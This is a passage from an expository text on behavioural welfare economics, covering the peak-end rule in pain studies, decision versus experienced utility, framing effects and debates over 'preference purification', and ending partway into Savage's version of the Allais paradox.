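The longer episode contains everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort, so its total utility is lower, but its peak-end average is better. In a study by Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman, people who were shown these two series of ratings judged the longer one much less unpleasant. The totals of 75 and 95 depend on treating the ratings as amounts, but the ranking doesn't, because adding five minutes rated 4 makes the episode worse as long as a 4 is unpleasant at all.

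The third axiom is the most controversial. A strenuous walk may make for a better afternoon than a book after a morning at a computer, but a worse one after a morning of tennis, so it seems wrong to value the afternoon separately. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reply that the axiom applies to feelings rather than activities. The walk will feel worse after a morning of tennis, so the person will rate it lower.

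The ratings must therefore capture every effect that one part of a life has on the experience of another. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) questions whether researchers can often find periods of life for which the measurements are both complete and independent of what surrounds them. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also sees philosophical problems with this axiom and with the theory's neutrality about time. Because only the time spent at each level of feeling matters, a holiday that gets steadily better has the same total utility as one with the same feelings in reverse order. The theory counts any enjoyment Ana gets from the improvement, since her ratings include it, but gives no weight to her opinion that an improving holiday is better.

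### Choosing the longer pain

People might judge other people's pain by its peak and end but be more careful with their own. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested this on 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. Seven minutes after the second trial, the experimenters asked each student which trial he would rather repeat.

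Of the 32 students, 22 chose to repeat the long trial, although the short one would have caused them less pain. During the trials the students had recorded their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them it fell noticeably in the last 30 seconds of the long trial, on average from 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these chose to repeat it. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and only five of them chose the long trial. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, since an ending that feels no better should not improve the memory. In a second experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

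The students did not seem to be trading extra pain for a better memory. Most said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although on average they knew it had lasted longer. They also took their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. In unpublished experiments, people who saw written descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. The students' choices therefore conflicted with a principle that most people accept when the comparison is explicit, so it is more reasonable to call those choices mistakes.

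Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the same idea on 682 hospital outpatients in Ontario. At the end of the examination, staff opened an envelope that randomly assigned the patient to normal care or to a modified ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes. The extra time was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. The patients did not know which group they were in.

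| | Normal ending | Modified ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Peak pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Later rating of total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The modified ending clearly improved patients' memories of the procedure, but its effect on their behaviour is much less certain. About half the patients had another colonoscopy over the following years, and the five-percentage-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. After adjusting for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and any abnormal findings, the researchers estimated that the modified ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%.

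The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain. The modified procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the average pain during them happened to be slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7), so total pain in the two groups was probably about the same. Peak and final pain also did not fully explain the patients' memories. Average pain predicted their later ratings better than either peak or final pain alone, and the length of the procedure barely predicted them.

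Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain to leave patients with a better memory of it. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, replies that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. Total utility itself can favour the longer procedure if it includes, as it should, the distress of remembering a bad colonoscopy and the chance that a doctor will catch a cancer because the patient was willing to come back. Prolonging the procedure only adds pain if the patient will never need another colonoscopy and will soon forget this one.

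### Choosing against expected happiness

These experiments concern people who misremember pain, but people might also choose something they expect to make them less happy because they want something else more. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues looked for such cases by describing pairs of options to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The 425 Denver patients who answered both questions about this pair responded as follows.

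| | Would choose more sleep | Would choose more money |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to be happier with more sleep | 58% | 12% |
| Expect to be happier with more money | 1% | 29% |

Across all the pairs, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. In the choice between money and sleep, 12% of respondents chose money against their expected happiness and only 1% chose sleep against it, whereas careless answers should go both ways about equally often. In every pair where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than expected it to make them happier. Among students who expected one option to make them happier, only 5% chose the other when deciding between an apple and an orange, compared with 38% when deciding between following a passion and a more practical career. Nearly all of that 38% chose the practical career.

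The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of choice, followed by sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this to 41%. It was a reasonable guide to choices between fruit but a worse one to the career decision, where it explained only 24% of the variation and the other aspects raised this to 37%.

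The choices were hypothetical, and asking people both questions may have led some to answer them differently. When separate groups answered each question, the average gap between the answers was about a third smaller. But only 7% of students said that any choices they had made against their expected happiness were mistakes, and 23% thought they would regret them. Some respondents also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose, which differed from what they expected to choose in 28% of cases. Factors other than happiness still mattered when the researchers used these answers instead, so weak self-control does not explain the whole gap.

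In later surveys, the same group no longer treats happiness as the main component of well-being. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, had about 4,600 Americans choose between improvements in different aspects of well-being, then estimated the weight of each aspect from their choices. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, extended the list to 126 aspects. One version of the paper uses over a million choices by 3,358 people, and another uses over half a million by 896 people. The results suggest that researchers may have overemphasised happiness and life satisfaction compared with family, security and health. An index of this kind treats happiness as one good among many and weights it by people's choices, so it is closer to decision utility than to Bentham's concept of utility.

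### What decision utility measures

"The weight of an outcome in a decision" can mean the weight that a choice implies, how the chooser expects the outcome to feel, or how good she judges it to be. For someone choosing between an apple and an orange, these three usually agree.

Decision utility and experienced utility differ when a person's choices vary. Suppose Ana has gum on Monday evening and a cigarette on Tuesday. On both evenings she expects the cigarette to feel better but judges the gum to be the better option. Yet her choices imply that she gives more weight to the gum on Monday and to the cigarette on Tuesday. An economist could average over many evenings, but the result would measure how often Ana gives in, not how much she expects to enjoy smoking or how she judges it.

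Decision utility and experienced utility also differ when people care about things they will never experience. Suppose Ana leaves her savings to her brother's children. She may enjoy thinking about the gift while she is alive, but she will feel nothing when they receive it. She gives the bequest a lot of weight in her choice and judges it to be good, yet the predicted utility of the children's receiving the money is zero. The gap between decision and experienced utility reveals an error in the toaster case, because the man wants toast without pain and doesn't get it, but not in Ana's case, because she was not trying to produce a feeling in herself.

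Even when someone does care about his own feelings, his choices may not show which outcome would feel better. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, considers a man who can split a cash prize fairly with a partner or keep it all. His well-being from an outcome x is

f(x) − α × [g(best available) − g(x)],

where f is how much he enjoys the outcome itself, g is how virtuous it is, and α is how guilty he feels about passing up a more virtuous option. Say the fair split has a virtue of 1 and an enjoyment of 2, keeping everything has a virtue of 0 and an enjoyment of 5, and α is 10. If he chooses the fair split, his well-being is 2. If he chooses to keep everything, it is 5 − 10 = −5. So he shares. But if someone else simply gave him the whole prize, he would have passed up nothing and his well-being would be 5.

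Now suppose he would enjoy keeping everything only at level 1. He still shares, but he would be worse off if someone gave him the whole prize. An observer sees the same choice in both cases, so cannot tell which one is true. Letting the man choose whether to have someone else impose the unequal split does not help, because he would feel guilty about choosing that too. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky try to solve the problem by combining choices with reports of the sensations that each outcome produces. They find that neither standard revealed-preference methods nor self-reported happiness is enough to measure welfare in such cases.

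### Evaluations made on demand

All of this assumes that there is a definite overall evaluation for researchers to find, which Bernheim (2016) doubts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. At a given moment, he writes, he may be troubled by a financial setback, happy about a success at work, worried about a family quarrel, pleased by the taste of a wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, but he has no further sensation of how well he is doing overall. He weighs these feelings against one another and comes up with an overall evaluation only when he has to make a choice or someone asks how he is.

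The weights may depend on the occasion. If the question had come just after a phone call from the bank, the financial setback would have counted for more. A person who gives similar answers on different days may only be combining her feelings in similar ways, not looking up a ranking stored in her head. On this view, "true preferences" and overall "experienced utility" are both fictions, though they may be useful in a model.

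Bernheim prefers choices to survey answers, even though people make up both on the spot, because when Ana chooses, she is trying to pick the option that is best for her, whereas when she answers a survey, she is picking words. An adviser also wants to pick the option that is best for her. At a party, a woman might say that wine would make her happier and then take a soda because she has to drive home. Her answer left out the drive because she doesn't take "happier" to include it. Asking about "life satisfaction" instead might cover more of what matters to her, but it doesn't ensure that she weighs those things as she would in a choice.

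This argument is stronger against surveys of overall happiness than against the pain studies. In a colonoscopy one feeling usually dominates, so there is little to combine. In an earlier colonoscopy study, the peak and end of an observer's minute-by-minute estimates of patients' pain predicted the patients' own later ratings well (correlation 0.71). That would be surprising if each patient's overall pain were a fiction. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin note that none of the episodes they studied mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, whereas Bernheim's evening contains both.

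His case for choices also depends on people choosing for their own benefit. Ana smoked in the rain for her flatmate's sake, so an adviser who wanted to promote Ana's own welfare could not infer from that choice that smoking in the rain was better for Ana.

### Replacing choice with experience

Someone who accepts these problems might still propose replacing decision utility with experienced utility, which has advantages in Ana's case. *Back to Bentham?* suggests that addicts who do not regret their addiction may be neglecting duration. If a cigarette gives her ten minutes of pleasure and she spends two hours in mild craving before the next one, the pleasure must be more than 12 times as intense as the craving for the cycle to be positive. She may instead compare the best moment she remembers with a mild irritation. Total utility also gives suffering from illness in thirty years the same weight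 as equal suffering tonight.

We still have to choose the right alternatives to compare by this sum. If Ana skips tonight's cigarette but doesn't quit, she may only make tonight's craving worse. Experienced utility could therefore favour smoking this evening and also favour a year without cigarettes.

A better measure of feeling does not give anyone the authority to act on it. Economists often say that people should be free to choose because they know what is good for them. The cold-water experiment weakens this argument, but Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say that they are not supporting paternalism, and that the value of freedom and the danger of abuse are sounder reasons to leave people alone.

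The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more basic objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it would seem to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were. If he is right, a measure that includes only experience leaves out something people want. Benjamin and colleagues point out that such thought experiments involve extreme situations, but the students who would give up some happiness for a practical career made a milder choice of the same kind.

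Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain make a person's life better or worse for them, may reply that the refusal comes from something other than a desire for contact with reality, such as fear that the machine will break down or attachment to a familiar life. Suppose Ana learned that she had been in the machine all along and could leave it for a real life she knew nothing about. If she hesitated, she must care about something besides contact with reality. But she might hesitate because she would miss her brother, even knowing that he was part of the simulation, and that is not obviously a concern about how her days feel.

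The hedonist's other reply is that refusing the machine shows what people want, not what is good for them. On this view, Ana may want real friends even though they benefit her only through the experiences they bring. The reply is consistent, and no survey could refute it, since it is not a claim about what people will choose. However, the hedonist cannot then cite people's desire for happiness as evidence that happiness is what benefits them. He needs another argument for that, and he has conceded that experienced utility does not represent what Ana wants.

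Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin avoid this dispute by claiming less than Bentham did. They apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has made experience a relevant standard. A hospital comparing two colonoscopy methods can easily make that judgement, but it would be much harder to defend for Ana's will, which takes effect only when she can no longer feel anything.

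## Correcting choices for framing effects and mistakes

Many economists would rather keep relying on people's choices, and correct the ones that are mistakes, than replace them with measurements of how people feel. The students who asked to repeat the longer spell in cold water had apparently misremembered it, so an adviser could reasonably disregard their choice. But this approach requires a way to recognise mistakes, which is hardest to find when a person chooses differently in different settings.

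### Choices that change with the setting

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to some students and asked whether they would sell them at each of a range of prices. Other students chose between a mug and each of the same sums of money. Both groups had the same options, a mug or the cash, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. The usual explanation is that sellers thought about losing a mug, choosers thought about gaining one, and people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

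Economists call the difference between the two questions a frame, meaning a feature of how a choice is presented that economists consider irrelevant to the value of the options. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that being told you already own a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly. But that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

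They make the same point about an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), who offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but this does not show that the apple is the right choice.

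Even an irrelevant number may affect what people will pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report six experiments on such "anchors". In one, which they also describe in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, business students were given a price made from the last two digits of their social security number. They said whether they would buy a product at that price, and then how much they would pay for it. Students whose numbers were in the bottom fifth valued a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, and those in the top fifth at $27.91. But after valuing one item, each student valued the others sensibly in relation to it. An economist who saw only these later valuations could easily conclude that they came from stable preferences.

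Later results suggest that the wine experiment overstates how much an anchor usually affects people's valuations. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

Choices can also conflict when the frame stays the same. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between safer and riskier options. In 1,614 cases, someone faced two versions of the same choice. The safer option paid slightly more on average than the riskier one in one version and slightly less in the other. In 6% of these cases, the person took the safer option only when it paid less. Some of these people may have been nearly indifferent between the options.

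The same problem arises in AI, where developers often train language models to give the answers that human raters prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from considerations that matter to them, from non-attitudes, which are answers given without any underlying preference. A rater who gives very different scores to routine greetings probably has no attitude to measure. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

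Some mistakes are easy to identify. Energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less for the same thing, so we can tell from the bill which choice was wrong. We have no similar test for whether someone should prefer a mug to $5, or an apple to a Mars bar.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

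Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) made these problems a matter of public policy. Suppose the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. She has to put something there, so she cannot give them what they would have chosen without her influence. Thaler and Sunstein recommend arranging the food to make customers better off, "as judged by themselves". That proviso is supposed to mean that she is helping customers get what they want, unlike a parent who overrules a two-year-old's wishes by limiting chocolate.

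When customers' choices change with the display, they do not show what the customers judge to be better. Thaler and Sunstein appeal instead to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A purified, or latent, preference is the ranking that a person would supposedly act on without errors of reasoning. Hausman, who defined preference as a total comparative evaluation, calls the attempt to recover this ranking "preference purification".

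As Infante and colleagues point out, the director can use this standard only if the purified ranking stays the same when she moves the food. If customers who reasoned perfectly would still favour whatever was at the front, she would have no more guidance than before.

### Counting only unambiguous choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank options directly from people's choices, without looking for an underlying ranking. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. They then say x is "unambiguously chosen" over y and write x P* y. When the frame changes the choice, they leave the two options unranked.

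Suppose a customer called Joe visits the cafeteria on many days. It sells cake, apples and a stale sandwich, though not always all three.

| Available | Joe's choice with cake displayed prominently | Joe's choice with apples displayed prominently |
|---|---|---|
| cake, apple, sandwich | cake | apple |
| cake, apple | cake | apple |
| cake, sandwich | cake | cake |
| apple, sandwich | apple | apple |

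Joe never takes the sandwich when he could have cake or an apple, so both rank above it. He sometimes takes cake over an apple and sometimes the reverse, so neither ranks above the other. That does not make him indifferent between them. If he were, he would always take the apple when it was slightly cheaper, but he might pay a few cents extra for cake when it is in front of him. The director can conclude that she should not serve Joe the sandwich, but she still doesn't know where to put the cake.

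Bernheim and Rangel's rule can never produce a cycle. The stamp collector from the first section, who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, must take one of the three when offered them all. If she takes A, she has chosen it when C was available, so C does not rank above A and there is no cycle. A still ranks above B, and B above C, because she never takes B when she could have A, or C when she could have B. But A does not rank above C, because she took C when those were the only two options. The ranking is therefore not transitive, although every finite menu has at least one option that no other option ranks above.

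The rule depends on separating the options from the frame. If "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" are different options, Joe has not been inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A planner choosing between a red car and a green one for Ana can consider which Ana would choose, because the colour doesn't depend on who decides. But the planner cannot give Ana a car "chosen by Ana on Monday", so who chooses and when are part of the frame.

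This test works well for the cafeteria display but less well for the man in the previous section who felt guilty if he chose to keep the whole prize. His guilt depended on who chose, yet the test would treat who chose as part of the frame. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line differently. Analysts who reach different conclusions can at least see where they disagree.

The rule gives little guidance in Ana's case. Suppose that in the morning she would choose not to smoke that evening, but in the evening she chooses a cigarette. Bernheim and Rangel consider a conflict of this form. Some people trust the earlier choice because the person makes it when temptation is distant, while others trust the later one because a person fully appreciates a reward only when it is near. The choices alone do not show which view is right, so Bernheim and Rangel would treat the time of choice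 as a frame and leave smoking and not smoking unranked.

### Discarding suspect choices

An analyst can get a more complete ranking by ignoring some choices. Suppose that when the cake is displayed prominently, its stand hides the apples, so Joe thinks there are none left. His choices of cake over an apple then don't show which he prefers. If the analyst ignores them, only his choices of an apple over cake remain, so the apple ranks above the cake. If the apple display had hidden the cake instead, the cake would rank above the apple.

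The full ranking therefore depends on which choices the analyst discards, and the table doesn't show which ones she should discard. She needs evidence that Joe could not see the apples or did not understand what was on offer. Showing that the cake was easier to notice is not enough, because an apple at the front is also easier to notice.

*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021) defends a stricter test, which Bernheim proposed. A choice is a mistake only if the chooser misdescribes the options, despite having information that would correct her, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Suppose a vegetarian with a sweet tooth turns down a mince pie for a worse snack because she thinks the pie contains meat. Her choice is a poor guide to what she wants, and we can explain why without claiming to know better than she does what a vegetarian should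 enjoy.

The experiments by Bernheim and colleagues compare this way of detecting mistakes with two alternatives. In the main experiment, 999 people made choices such as whether to take a fixed sum or some chance of winning $30. The fixed sum was $1 more than the lottery's average payout in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half. Someone who cared only about the average payout would have taken the fixed sum half the time, but participants took it about three-quarters of the time. This might have been because they disliked risk or because they were making mistakes.

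The researchers tested participants' understanding by asking them to write down the chances and prizes for each option. Those who did so correctly took the fixed sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, so misunderstanding the lottery did not explain people's caution.

The researchers also asked people to rate their confidence in their choices from 0 to 100. When confidence was below 50, people took the safer option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. If low confidence is a sign of a mistake, people were making a mistake when they chose the riskier option.

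For the third test, the researchers turned the lotteries into arithmetic problems. A 50% chance of $30, for example, became a certain payment of 0.5 × $30. The larger sum was now the right answer. But when one option was a plain sum and the other needed a calculation, people chose the plain sum 64% of the time instead of half. If a similar pattern in an arithmetic problem is a sign of a mistake, then caution about the lotteries was also a mistake.

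| Evidence of a mistake | What it implies about caution |
|---|---|
| The person gets the chances or prizes wrong | Misunderstanding does not explain it |
| The person has little confidence in the choice | A lack of caution is the mistake |
| People make similar errors in arithmetic problems | Caution is the mistake |

Bernheim and colleagues find serious problems with both alternatives. People often reported low confidence because they knew the lottery might not pay, which is no reason to think they chose badly. Errors in the arithmetic problems were much less common among people who understood that there was no risk. Checking people's understanding is more reliable, but it missed about a quarter of the wrong answers in those problems.

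That method would also detect no mistake in Joe's choice on a day when he can see both the cake and the apples. It wouldn't help with Ana either, because she knows what a cigarette is and what it does.

### Correcting choices with a model

Another approach is to model how people choose, decide which parts of the model represent errors, and remove those parts. Infante and colleagues discuss a method that Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, who earlier answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor wants to follow the patient's preferences, but her answers do not fit expected utility theory.

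Suppose the patient said that living with her illness would be exactly as good as an operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, the illness has a utility of 0.9, by the same method that gave Ana's gum a utility of 1/4. If the available operation has only an 80% chance of success, its expected utility is 0.8, so the doctor should not operate.

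But people do not usually respond to probabilities in proportion to their size. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe actual choices, represents this with a weighting function *w*. Suppose the patient's answers to other questions suggest that w(0.9) = 0.71, meaning that a 90% chance has the effect on her choices that 71% would have on someone who took probabilities at face value. Her answer about the operation then implies

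u(illness) = w(0.9) × u(full health) = 0.71 × 1 = 0.71.

The doctor treats the weighting as an error and goes back to the true probabilities when comparing treatments.

| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of living with the illness | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Expected utility of the operation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recommendation | do not operate | operate |

The patient said that an operation would need a 90% chance of success to be as good as living with her illness. She would presumably refuse one with an 80% chance. The corrected model still recommends that operation, supposedly on the basis of her own preferences.

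Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker accept this kind of result because they believe expected utility theory is the right standard for such decisions. They regard inconsistent answers as a flaw in the survey, and would prefer to interview the patient and let her reconsider. Their method also removes loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, which is the usual explanation for the price of the mugs.

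Infante and colleagues ask what mistake the patient has made. The survey gave the chance as 90%, and she would have said 90% if asked. She chose *as if* she thought it was 71%, but she had no such belief. Expected utility theory predicts many choices fairly well because people generally like bigger prizes and better odds. This does not mean that people calculate expected utilities in their heads and that something then interferes with the calculation.

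They would accept the method for a more modest purpose, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to someone with two homes. The map is useful even though it doesn't establish where that person really lives. A doctor can likewise use a simplified model to reach a decision without claiming that the patient secretly agreed with it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker sometimes defend their method this way, as the best a professional can do with "quick and dirty data".

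The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use a model to correct a clearer error. A man who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 on a coin toss apparently thinks that rain is more than 50% likely. If weather records show that it rains on only one day in ten in such conditions, his belief is probably wrong. An adviser can then correct a belief that the man really holds and work out what he would have chosen with a better one.

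### Learning from people who ignore the frame

In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck start from people whose choices do not depend on the frame. Suppose the cafeteria randomly chooses each day whether to put cake or apples at the front. When cake is at the front, 70% of customers take it and the rest take an apple. When apples are at the front, 40% take cake and the rest take an apple.

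If the display only attracts people to the item at the front, then the 40% who take cake when the apples are at the front would also take it when the cake is at the front. Under the same assumption, 30% of customers would take an apple under either display, and the remaining 30% take whatever is at the front. If people who would make the same choice under both displays prefer what they choose, then 40 out of every 70 of them, or about 57%, prefer cake.

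The choices of customers who follow the display do not show what they prefer. The share of all customers who prefer cake could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of these customers do, to 70%, if they all do. To narrow this range, the analyst has to make an assumption about how they compare with other customers. She might assume, for example, that they have the same preferences as others of the same age and income. But people who care little about food may be more likely to follow the display, and may also have different tastes.

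The method can help the director choose a display for a crowd, but it is much less useful for Joe, who always follows the display. At best, the analyst can use it to guess his preference between cake and apples based on people who behave differently. It also assumes that he has such a preference.

### Whether a ranking lies underneath

Infante and colleagues see no general reason to make that assumption. They argue that economists who try to purify preferences treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists attribute missed information, miscalculation and giving in to temptation to the shell, and try to work out what the agent inside would have done. Few economists would describe people this way, but the method requires Joe to be able to form a consistent ranking once his errors are removed.

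Psychologists can explain Joe's choices without assuming any such capacity. He pays more attention to how good the cake would taste when it is at the front, and thinks more about his health when the apples are at the front. The same process explains both choices, and calling one of them correct adds nothing to the explanation.

Some economists might identify the inner agent with System 2, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to the quick, automatic thinking of System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate thinking probably evolved later, to help automatic thinking when it runs into difficulty. If so, there is no obvious reason to expect deliberate thinking to produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

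They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise just like Joe. They ask whether he would choose the same thing wherever the cake was.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how each snack would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But this knowledge may not determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If it doesn't, he has no overall preference between the snacks, but he still feels drawn to the one at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. Perfect reasoning might therefore leave Joe's choices unchanged.

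The dealer's exploitation of the stamp collector doesn't show that a rational person should settle on one answer and stick to it, because someone who never trades anything is also safe from exploitation. He keeps a mug if he starts with a mug, and keeps $5 if he starts with $5, so no single ranking of mugs and money explains his behaviour.

Thoma takes the objection more seriously, but agrees that it would not rescue purification. If SuperReasoner had to choose a ranking arbitrarily, there would be no way to work out which one he would choose. Even if there were, his arbitrary choice would not show what Joe wants. (Savage, faced with conflicting choices between Allais's lotteries, did settle on one answer, but only by thinking about the problem in a new way.)

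Hausman replied that he neither believes in an inner rational agent nor needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We then know enough about what matters most to him to say that he would prefer fruit if he were free of certain flaws. Hausman also denies that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. He treats purified preferences as evidence about a person's good, which can be useful even if it is imperfect.

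Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* by filling in the story. Joe thinks that health and appearance matter, but so do small pleasures. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, but also thinks there should be room for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, with the cake in front of him, he weighs all this and takes the cake. Later, looking at his waistline in the mirror, he weighs it again and regrets his choice. But if he had been unable to afford the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments best represents his real self would not help, because his answer might also depend on when we ask.

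This is a good reply about Joe, but Hausman's argument works better for Ana. Even while lighting a cigarette on the balcony, she thinks she should not smoke, so her judgement does not change with the setting as Joe's does. An adviser could use this stable judgement, but would learn it by asking Ana what she thinks, not by removing errors from her choices.

Defenders of purification can also ask only whether Joe's attitudes fit together, without looking for a reasoning process inside him. Broome and other philosophers understand one kind of rationality this way. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires taking the fruit, and intends to take the cake, his attitudes conflict, however he came to have them. His purified preferences would be those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes did not conflict but were otherwise as close as possible to his own.

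This gives the phrase "purified preference" a clear meaning, but it may not give Joe a unique ranking. He could remove the conflict either by deciding to take the fruit or by no longer intending to stay healthy. Either way, he changes one intention, so it is hard to say which imaginary Joe is closer to the real one. A defender might reasonably break the tie by pointing out that health is usually good for people, but would then be relying on a view about what is good for people in general, not just on what Joe thinks.

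In *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* (2022), Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev describe a related problem as an "impossibility result". They identify four principles behind different ways of defining welfare. One, consumer sovereignty, connects what is good for a person with what she chooses. Another, normative context-independence, requires that the preferences that count stay the same across settings. It is hard to keep both principles when people's choices change with the setting. Purification needs context-independence, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that the case for it is weak in precisely these situations. They conclude that there might be no general way to find true preferences behind incoherent choices. Purification could still succeed in particular cases, such as the energy tariffs.

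### Building preferences from desires

Thoma accepts much of this criticism but thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's rule survives it. She argues that anyone who believes in purified preferences faces a dilemma. If these preferences are real states of mind, then Joe secretly prefers the apple even as he takes the cake, and everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement. That is hard to believe. If they are only what he would prefer under better conditions, they may have little to do with what he wants now. Thoma might no longer want to read if she knew everything ever published, but that would be no reason to take away her books today.

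Her solution is to start with desires instead of preferences. Joe wants his snacks to be tasty, healthy and cheap, and he forms a preference by combining these desires when he has to choose. A choice is mistaken if another available option would have served his desires better. The vegetarian who turned down the mince pie made this kind of mistake, because the pie was sweet and contained no meat.

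Joe's desires may not be precise enough to settle every choice. Suppose he can have a snack that is healthy and tasty but expensive, one that is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, or one that is cheap and healthy but bland. There may be no fact about which serves his desires best. If he takes whichever is at eye level, each choice may be a reasonable way to combine his desires. Thoma therefore thinks Bernheim and Rangel are right to leave such options unranked. But Joe's refusal of the stale sandwich suggests that the sandwich serves his desires worse however he combines them.

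This explains why a consistent choice can be informative even if Joe has no ranking stored in his head. It also gives the analyst a reason to be cautious about discarding choices. Without clear evidence of a mistake, she cannot tell whether Joe has combined his desires badly or just differently from how she would.

Thoma admits that her view still permits some paternalism, since an adviser may sometimes correct how people pursue their aims, though not the aims themselves. Someone who respects people's freedom to be wrong about what is good for them may wonder why that freedom doesn't extend to how they pursue it. Sugden avoids the problem because he judges policies by the opportunities they give people, not by how well people use those opportunities.

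Thoma's account starts from a person's desires, whether or not the person has examined them. Joe may never have asked himself whether he ought to care so much about sweetness, but his liking for it still helps determine what is in his interest. That seems right for the vegetarian and her mince pie. It also means that Ana's desire for nicotine counts along with her desire for healthy lungs. She is not mistaken about how to get nicotine, and Thoma's account gives no reason to ignore that desire just because she wishes she did not have it.

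## What people do when asked to reconsider their choices

An analyst can point out where people's choices conflict and let them decide what to change, instead of correcting the choices for them. The statistician Leonard Savage did this with his own choices. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais showed him hypothetical gambles like the lotteries in the first section, and Savage's answers broke an axiom of his own theory.

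### Savage's reversal

Savage's version of the problem has two separate choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

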